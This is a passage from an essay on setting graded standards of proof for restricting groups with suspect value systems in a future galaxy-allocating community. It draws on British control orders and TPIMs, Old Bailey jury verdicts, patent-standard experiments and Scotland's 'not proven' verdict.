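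Waiting is dangerous if an abhorrent system could use the first period to launch probes that nobody can recall. Suppose such a launch would cause all 100 units of harm, and the tribunal could prevent it by reducing the group's share immediately, which has an expected loss of 25 units. Supervising first is still better if the chance that an abhorrent system would launch probes is below about 30%. If the system can also hide from inspectors, the limit falls to about 17%, because the tribunal gets much weaker evidence for taking the same kind of risk.

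Permanent exclusion should normally come last because it can't be undone, whereas a tribunal that starts by supervising a group can still exclude it later. Exclusion also leaves the group without resources, so it cannot show that it would have used them well, and the community may never find out that it made a mistake. A tribunal that is too lenient is more likely to discover its mistake, at least if the group can't hide.

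A community could make exclusion partly reversible by leaving the withheld galaxies empty for a time. If it found and undid half of its mistaken exclusions before they did much damage, the wrong from exclusion would fall from 120 units to 60. With the other losses unchanged, the threshold for exclusion would fall from 0.89 to 0.67. The evidence clearing these groups could not come from how they used the galaxies, so it would have to come from another source, such as a witness who admitted lying.

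### British control orders

Over two decades, Britain has changed the proof it requires for restricting terrorism suspects. In 2004 its highest court ruled that the government could not detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial while leaving British suspects free. Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which ministers could impose on suspects of any nationality. In 2011 it replaced control orders with terrorism prevention and investigation measures, or TPIMs.

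Both kinds of order restrict people whom the government considers dangerous but cannot prosecute. The measures can include an electronic tag, a ban on entering certain places, and limits on phones, bank accounts and meetings. The harshest is relocation, which forces someone to move to another part of the country. These are the main changes:

| Act | What the Home Secretary needed | Maximum length | Relocation |
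|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | "Reasonable grounds for suspecting" involvement in terrorism | None | Yes |
| 2011 | "Reasonably believes" the person is or was involved | Two years | No |
| 2015 | "Satisfied, on the balance of probabilities" | Two years | Yes |
| 2021 | "Reasonably believes" | Five years | Yes |

Opposition parties objected to the low standard of proof in the *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* and wanted the balance of probabilities instead. According to Statewatch's *The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005*, however, the deal taking shape on the last day of debate concerned an expiry clause and left the standard unchanged. Official notes to the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* describe belief as a higher test than suspicion. Courts have held that suspicion requires a minister to believe only that someone may be a terrorist (Hall 2020, *Note on Counter-Terrorism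 and Sentencing Bill*).

The *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* raised the standard again and brought back relocation. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, said the threat had changed and presented both measures as part of a package recommended by David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. In Hansard's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Debate* (2014), she described the existing standard as "reasonable suspicion", although the 2011 Act had already replaced suspicion with belief.

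In 2020 the government proposed to return to suspicion and abolish the two-year limit. A Home Office factsheet, *Changes to TPIM Standard of Proof and Time Limit* (2021), gives three situations in which the lower standard might help. Police might arrest a suspected radicaliser but lack the evidence to prosecute. Someone might move quickly from watching terrorist material online to posing a threat. Or a person might return from fighting in Syria, where evidence is hard to gather. The factsheet also says that weaker proof would not put more innocent people at risk, because officials would recommend an order only for someone who threatened national security. This is unconvincing, since the standard is meant to protect people whom officials have misjudged.

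Hall, who had become the independent reviewer, saw no need for the change. Even the harshest measures had remained practical under the existing standard, since three of the five people under TPIMs in November 2019 had been relocated. He thought harsher measures needed more safeguards, and warned that officials could misread fragmentary intelligence or overstate someone's commitment to a cause. Anderson, by then in the House of Lords, asked why the law should change if the standard had never stopped an order that ministers wanted. The government eventually settled for reasonable belief and a five-year limit.

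Only the 2015 change clearly required stronger proof for harsher restrictions. In 2011, Parliament required more proof for milder measures, and in 2021 it allowed longer orders on what the government considered weaker proof. The size of the 2021 reduction is disputed. Anderson regarded reasonable belief and the balance of probabilities as practically the same, while a Scottish National Party MP pointed out that the government's notes described reasonable belief as a lower standard, according to Hansard's *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill* (2021).

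It is hard to tell whether any of these changes affected who came under restriction. The absence of refusals may mean that the higher standard was easy to meet, or that officials never put forward the weaker cases. The orders are also rare. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* that only two were in force at the end of November 2025.

### Years that add up

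Restrictions accumulated over time under British control orders, which ministers could renew every 12 months. Of the 45 people ever placed under one, 15 stayed under it for more than two years, including three for more than four.

Hansard's *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill Debate* (2021) records Anderson's account of the change from control orders to TPIMs. At the end of 2011, four people had already spent more than two years under control orders. They moved to TPIMs and, as he remembered it, served another two years. The new limit did not count the time they had already served, just as a careless tribunal does not count earlier cuts to a value system's share.

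Anderson proposed an amendment that would have dealt with part of this problem. Suspicion would have been enough for the first year, but the Home Secretary would have needed to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities for any further year. The standard of proof would then have depended on the restriction's total length. He withdrew the amendment at that stage, and said he might have been too ready to compromise over the first year, since the government had given little evidence that it needed a lower standard at all.

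Measures can also accumulate. Hall describes "new variant" TPIMs, in which ministers impose fewer measures and may not have to prove every detail of someone's involvement. This sensibly matches proof to severity, provided ministers cannot add the remaining measures later on the same evidence. Another approach is a separate, limited order for a particular danger. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Fifth Report of the Independent Reviewer* (2010) recommended a travel restriction order for people the government mainly wanted to keep from going abroad.

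A long list of conditions also makes a breach weaker evidence. A TPIM could include up to 14 measures, and breaking any of them was a crime. Suppose a benign group has a 5% chance of accidentally breaching each of 14 conditions, independently of the others. It then has a 51% chance of breaching at least one. Even if every group with an abhorrent system breached at least one, a breach would raise the probability that a group's system is abhorrent only from 0.5 to 0.66. A tribunal that treated a breach as strong evidence would be punishing groups for the number of conditions it had imposed on them.

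### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date makes somebody decide whether a restriction should continue. Without one, officials have little reason to end it, because they will get the blame if the person they release turns out to be dangerous. Anderson asked who would want to be the civil servant who recommended ending a restriction, or the minister who agreed. He attended the meetings at which officials reviewed each TPIM, and found that the two-year limit made them think harder about what would happen when the TPIM ended. They began to plan a suitable job or course for the person, and new relationships away from former associates.

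A fixed end date lets a dangerous person wait. The Home Office worried about people "biding time" until their two years were up, and Anderson agreed that some might lie low. If a value system's supporters plan to use galaxies for billions of years, even a thousand years of good behaviour might be a short wait. A fixed date makes a clean record weaker evidence, because supporters of an abhorrent system know how long they have to pretend.

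When a restriction expires, there should be a new hearing, with the burden of proof still on the accusers. Under the 2011 Act, once someone had spent two years under a TPIM, ministers could impose another only if the person had engaged in new terrorism-related activity. This stopped ministers from relying on the old evidence indefinitely, but it also meant that a restriction that had prevented new activity could not be renewed. Anderson said fresh evidence rarely came to light.

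New Zealand has done almost the opposite with Brenton Tarrant, the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. The New Zealand Gazette (2026) reports that the expiry of his designation as a terrorist entity is paused while he is in prison. The prime minister must review the designation every three years, but may find it no longer justified only if none of its effects is necessary or desirable for preventing or suppressing terrorism. Keeping the restriction by default makes sense for a convicted mass murderer, but would be a bad model for a group that might be innocent.

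A tribunal could instead reconsider all the evidence at each renewal, counting each piece once and including the group's record under supervision. In the example with good inspectors, one clean record lowers the probability to 0.17, still above the 0.125 threshold for supervision. A second clean record, if independent of the first, lowers it to 0.04, and the group gets its full share back. If abhorrent systems have only a 0.2 chance of discovery in each period, it takes 12 clean records to get below the threshold.

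Even 12 might not be enough, because a system that hides well once will probably do so again. Suppose three-quarters of abhorrent systems can hide perfectly, and inspectors have a 0.8 chance of catching each of the others in any period. After one clean period, the probability that the group is abhorrent is 0.46, as before. After ten, it rises to 0.56, because a benign group would probably have committed an accidental breach by then, while a perfect deceiver would not. More years of the same inspections can therefore never clear a benign group. The tribunal would need a different test, such as surprise visits or inspectors with new equipment.

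Fresh proof also takes time to prepare. Tim Jacques, a senior counter-terrorism police officer, told Parliament that gathering evidence again for a new TPIM took 12 months for one person whose earlier TPIM had ended and 16 months for another. A gap that long could be disastrous if a group were ready to launch probes. The tribunal should therefore start the renewal hearing well before the restriction expires, and might allow one short extension if the hearing runs late.

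Renewals can also become routine. The power to impose TPIMs expires every five years unless the government obtains an extension, and it has been extended twice. The current period ends on 13 December 2026. In October, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) listed a draft order to continue the power. A community could make its own renewals harder by requiring new judges or a larger majority each time.

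### A way back to a full share

Groups have more reason to behave well if good behaviour can restore what they have lost. The same House of Lords committee describes a pilot scheme in England in which judges oversee offenders serving community or suspended sentences. The judges can relax an offender's conditions for good progress, or respond to poor progress with more drug tests, more court reviews or a short time in jail. A tribunal could similarly require fewer inspections as a group builds a clean record, although this would also reward skilled deceivers.

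Restoring a reduced share is harder, because other groups may have settled the withheld galaxies. The community could keep these galaxies in reserve until the restricted group had been given several chances to clear its name. This would also give rivals less reason to invent accusations, since they would not receive the galaxies straight away. However, nobody would benefit from the galaxies in the meantime, and the loss would grow each time the restriction was renewed. If the loss were too great, the community could let other groups use the galaxies temporarily, provided they left no permanent settlements.

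The tribunal should restore resources in an order that keeps its mistakes reversible. It could begin with nearby planets, where inspectors can still intervene, and end with distant galaxies, which it could never take back.

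## Do decision-makers keep graded standards apart?

A graded scheme relies on people to apply the standard in the rules, and research on juries gives some reason to doubt that they would. In the nineteenth century, London juries became more likely to convict people of a crime after Parliament abolished the death penalty for it, even though the prosecution still had to prove the same things.

### Harsher penalties

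Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Parliament abolished the death penalty one crime at a time (for example, animal theft in 1832, burglary in 1837 and rape in 1841), so the researchers could compare verdicts for each crime before and after its reform with verdicts for crimes whose penalty stayed the same. The death-penalty results are based on about 105,000 verdicts from 1803 to 1871, from an archive of more than 200,000 trials.

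| Outcome | Change after abolition |
|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 percentage points |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 points |
| Guilty of a lesser charge, among those convicted | −15.3 points |
| Jury recommended mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 points |

The first result is the weakest. The data cover only 25 categories of crime, and the rise is no longer statistically significant in Bindler and Hjalmarsson's more cautious test, which allows for the small number of categories. The other three results remain significant in that test.

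The effect also varied widely by type of crime. In an interview for Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020), Hjalmarsson said that convictions for violent and sexual crimes rose by 37%, while convictions for property crimes hardly changed. But juries in property cases became 21% more likely to convict on the original charge. Before the reforms, a jury could often save a thief from hanging by finding that the goods were worth less than a legal limit, such as five shillings. Most violent crimes had no lesser version, so a jury that wanted to avoid a death sentence had to acquit.

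A second change gave similar results. The American Revolution suddenly stopped Britain from transporting convicts to the colonies, and many went to prison instead, which was probably a milder punishment. *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (American Economic Association, 2018) found that the conviction rate for crimes that did not carry the death penalty rose by about 5 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because almost every crime was affected, which left no good comparison group, and the war may have changed other things too. When transportation resumed, convictions fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

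Better evidence could also have raised the conviction rate. Bindler and Hjalmarsson searched the trial records for words such as "police" and "witness" and found no sign that the evidence had improved, but counting words is a crude way to measure evidence. The trials were also very different from modern ones. They lasted about eight minutes on average in the early 1800s, and the same jury heard many cases in a row.

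Even if the penalty caused the change, jurors may have been sure of the defendant's guilt and refused to let the law hang him (jury nullification), rather than demanding more proof. The theft cases favour this explanation. A jury that convicted someone of stealing less than five shillings had accepted that he was a thief, and may have undervalued the goods to save his life. The drop in recommendations for mercy also fits, since juries made them only after finding someone guilty. In violent cases, an acquittal could have come from doubt or sympathy, but sympathy seems to have played some part. Abolition raised the conviction rate for violent crimes by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men, so juries had apparently been more reluctant to send women to their deaths.

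Experiments can isolate the effect of the penalty by giving everyone the same case, but their results conflict. Norbert Kerr, an American psychologist, found in 1978 that mock jurors were less willing to convict when the penalty was harsher. Kaplan and Krupa tested 215 people for *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts* (1986) and found that severity can have this effect when someone else controls the punishment. Four experiments published together in 1994 found no effect, although the penalties ranged from a few years in prison to life. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, which may make them less cautious than real ones. Ross cites the London study and some of the mock-jury research to support his view that harsher punishments need stronger proof, but he warns that jury research has serious methodological problems and that other readings are possible.

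If people do become more cautious only when the penalty is extreme, exclusion is the restriction most likely to be affected. Its threshold of 0.89 in the original loss table already reflects how badly exclusion would wrong a benign group. Suppose a tribunal's members feel uneasy about taking everything from a group, and so give the added wrong twice its weight in the table. Their real threshold becomes 160/170, or 0.94. At a probability of 0.92, they would reduce the group's share rather than exclude it, although under the original table reduction has an expected loss of 12.4 and exclusion only 9.6.

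That mistake is fairly small because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. It would be larger if the members objected to exclusion itself, as the London juries may have objected to hanging. They would refuse to exclude a group even at a probability of 0.99, where the expected loss is 10.3 from a reduced share and only 1.2 from exclusion. More evidence would help with the first kind of reluctance but not the second. The community could offset the first kind by writing a lower threshold into the rules, but it would have to know how far the members were shifting the standard. The London figures can't be used to estimate that shift because they record verdicts but not how sure the juries were.

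Having one body decide the facts and another choose the restriction might not stop the likely restriction from influencing the first body. At the Old Bailey, judges chose the sentences, but juries knew what was likely to follow a conviction. For the separation to work, a panel that estimated the probability would have to do so without knowing which restriction the accusers wanted, but it could often guess from the accusation.

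### Changing the instructions

Surveys suggest that jurors see less difference between the standards than judges do. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation: An Experiment from Patent Law* (Schwartz and Seaman, 2013) describes two surveys that asked people to express the standards as probabilities. Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan questioned judges and potential jurors in the early 1970s, and C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges about a decade later.

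| Standard | Judges (McCauliff, average) | Judges (Simon and Mahan, median) | Jurors (Simon and Mahan, median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 75% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | – | – |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 88% | 86% |

The judges Simon and Mahan surveyed put the criminal standard 34 percentage points above the ordinary civil one, but the jurors put it only 11 points above. There were only about 70 jurors, all from one county in Illinois. In a later survey in Wyoming, 38% of 68 people who had just served on civil juries similarly confused the two standards, thinking that the plaintiff had to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

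What people say about a standard may differ from how they use it. Schwartz and Seaman therefore gave 500 Americans a short description of a dispute over a golf ball patent and asked them to decide whether the patent was invalid because the design was too obvious. The dispute was inspired by a real case in which two juries had reached opposite conclusions.

Each participant received one of three instructions. One required clear and convincing evidence that the design was obvious, and another required a preponderance of the evidence. The third also required clear and convincing evidence, but added that evidence the patent office had never seen makes this standard easier to meet. It was based on a 2011 case in which Microsoft asked the U.S. Supreme Court to make patents easier to challenge. The Court kept the clear and convincing standard but said that juries could be told when the patent office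 had never seen some of the evidence.

| Instruction | Participants | Found the patent invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 166 | 27.1% |
| Clear and convincing evidence, with the added sentence | 172 | 43.6% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 162 | 38.3% |

People responded to the stated standard. The 11-point gap between the two plain instructions was statistically significant and in the intended direction. But adding a single sentence about the evidence removed the effect of the higher standard. Schwartz and Seaman had expected this third instruction to give a result between the other two, but they could not distinguish its result statistically from that of the preponderance instruction.

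The size of these effects is uncertain. An earlier pilot with 150 law students found no significant difference between the instructions. Schwartz and Seaman later tested three wordings of the added sentence on 603 new people, and 32.8% of those given the original wording found the patent invalid, compared with 43.6% the first time. They advise against comparing the two rounds because they recruited different people several months apart. Still, the 11-point fall with the same instruction is as large as the gap between the two standards. The participants also read about a page of text and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and argue with one another.

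Real patent cases show no clear effect either. In one comparison that Schwartz and Seaman describe, challengers with new evidence won 32% of the time between 1966 and 1982, when the researchers say courts required a preponderance, and 34% between 2008 and 2010, under the stricter standard. But judges decided nearly all the earlier cases, and juries decided most of the later ones. A stricter standard may also change which disputes reach trial, because parties settle those whose outcome they can predict.

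The wording of a standard can matter more than its name. In a London School of Economics experiment in the early 1970s, mock juries heard a recorded rape trial. They convicted most often on a preponderance of the evidence, and only slightly less often under one explanation of reasonable doubt. They convicted much less often under another explanation, which told them to feel "sure and certain" of guilt. Two juries told to apply the same criminal standard could therefore differ more than a civil jury and a criminal one.

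Stating standards as numbers may help decision-makers keep them apart. In two experiments with psychology students, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found in 1985 that stricter standards significantly reduced verdicts for the plaintiff when the instructions gave a probability, but not when they used ordinary legal language. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of this research, reports that stricter standards also reduced these verdicts when the instructions combined numbers with legal language.

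A tribunal for value systems could state its thresholds as numbers from the start, although this would not satisfy those who, like Gardiner, doubt that a standard of proof is a probability. It should also be careful about adding comments on particular evidence to its rules. Suppose the rules for exclusion required the tribunal to take a breach of supervision especially seriously. The tribunal might then exclude groups on evidence that should only have reduced their shares, even though the stated threshold was still 0.89.

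### A verdict in between

Scottish juries used to have three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect, so the third verdict should not have changed how much proof a juror needed to convict.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) tested this with 64 mock juries. Each jury watched an hour-long video of a rape or assault trial and then discussed it for up to 90 minutes. The researchers varied the number of verdicts available, the size of the jury and the majority it needed. They made the evidence finely balanced to encourage discussion of "not proven".

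Of the 32 juries that could choose "not proven", 26 acquitted the defendant, 24 with "not proven" and two with "not guilty". Jurors often understood "not proven" as the verdict for someone who was probably guilty but whose guilt the prosecution had not proved. Those who chose "not guilty" tended to think that the defendant was innocent or that a witness had lied. Jurors also thought that "not proven" left a stigma, so some defendants who would otherwise have been found "not guilty" might have left court under suspicion.

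Among the 863 jurors who gave their own opinions, significantly fewer favoured conviction when the third verdict, "not proven", was available. This was true before the discussion as well as after it, so the difference did not depend on jurors bargaining with one another. The study did not find a significant difference in how often whole juries convicted, but with 64 juries it could have detected only a large one.

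Some jurors may have chosen "not proven" because they misunderstood what it meant. A fairly common mistake was to think that prosecutors could retry someone after "not proven" but not after "not guilty". A juror who believed this had a good reason to choose "not proven" when in doubt, because it seemed to keep the case open.

The study and its use in reform have both been criticised. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reports on University College London research that casts doubt on whether mock juries are a good guide to real ones. According to Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland thought the 2019 findings should not be the basis for changing the verdicts, the size of juries or the majority they need. It was also worried about changing one feature in isolation. The study's results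 give grounds for that worry, because support for conviction was highest in 15-person juries with two verdicts and a simple majority, which is the system Scotland would have had if it had removed "not proven" and changed nothing else. In 2025 the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish "not proven", and the same law raised the majority needed for a conviction to two-thirds.

"Not proven" attracted jurors who were in doubt, whereas a lesser charge can also attract jurors who are sure of guilt but dislike the penalty. Dislike of the penalty seems to explain the lesser convictions in the Old Bailey property cases, because they became less common once the full charge no longer carried a death sentence. Decision-makers could use a middle tier for value systems for both reasons. They might supervise a harmless group as a precaution because they suspected it, or a dangerous one because they were reluctant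 to exclude it.

Under the loss table, supervising a group with a 0.05 probability of being abhorrent, instead of leaving it alone, adds 6 units of expected loss. Supervising a group at 0.95 instead of excluding it adds 23. The second mistake is nearly four times as bad, but there may be far more groups at 0.05. If there were a hundred of them for every group at 0.95, needless supervision would add 600 units of expected loss for every 23 from failing to exclude.

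Exclusions should become rarer after the community adds a middle tier, because lighter options raise the threshold for exclusion. A drop would therefore not by itself be a sign of error. Scotland's "not proven" verdict is a better test of whether a middle option distorts decisions, because it gave jurors no new legal outcome. It is also a reason to doubt Siegel and Strulovici's argument for a lighter sentence on weaker evidence, which is based on a fixed threshold for conviction. If the extra verdict makes jurors less willing to convict, some of the benefit could be lost.

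### Judges and officials

A permanent tribunal for value systems could publish its reasons, whereas juries give none. This might make it more reliable, because others could check whether it had treated similar groups alike. But the tribunal would often have to predict what a group would do with resources the group did not yet have, which is harder than a jury's usual task of deciding whether one past act happened.

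Professional judges separate the civil and criminal standards more clearly than jurors do, but they have trouble with the lower standards. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a survey of judges, found that they gave almost the same probability for probable cause as for a preponderance of the evidence, although the law treats these as different standards. Their answers for probable cause and reasonable suspicion also varied widely. Supervision, the tier that would affect the most groups, would depend on a similarly low standard, so two honest tribunals might disagree about it most.

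Officials also respond to the severity of a penalty. Hjalmarsson describes a study by David Bjerk of American "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a lesser charge when one of these laws would otherwise have applied. Similarly, investigators who thought exclusion too harsh could ask only for supervision before a tribunal had heard the case.

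One verdict can also influence the next. Hjalmarsson says that when an Old Bailey jury convicted one defendant, it became 7–14% more likely to convict the next. A tribunal that had just excluded one group might likewise be readier to exclude another, even if the rules and the evidence were the same.

A community could test for these habits before giving a tribunal any power. It could send the same invented case to many panels, tell some that the accusers want supervision and others that they want exclusion, and ask each how likely the group is to be abhorrent. If the answers differed by restriction, the panels would be letting severity affect how they read the evidence. The community could then change only the stated threshold and see whether the panels' decisions changed with it. Panels that knew the case was invented might behave better than they would when the stakes were real, so the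 community should hide a few test cases among the real ones.
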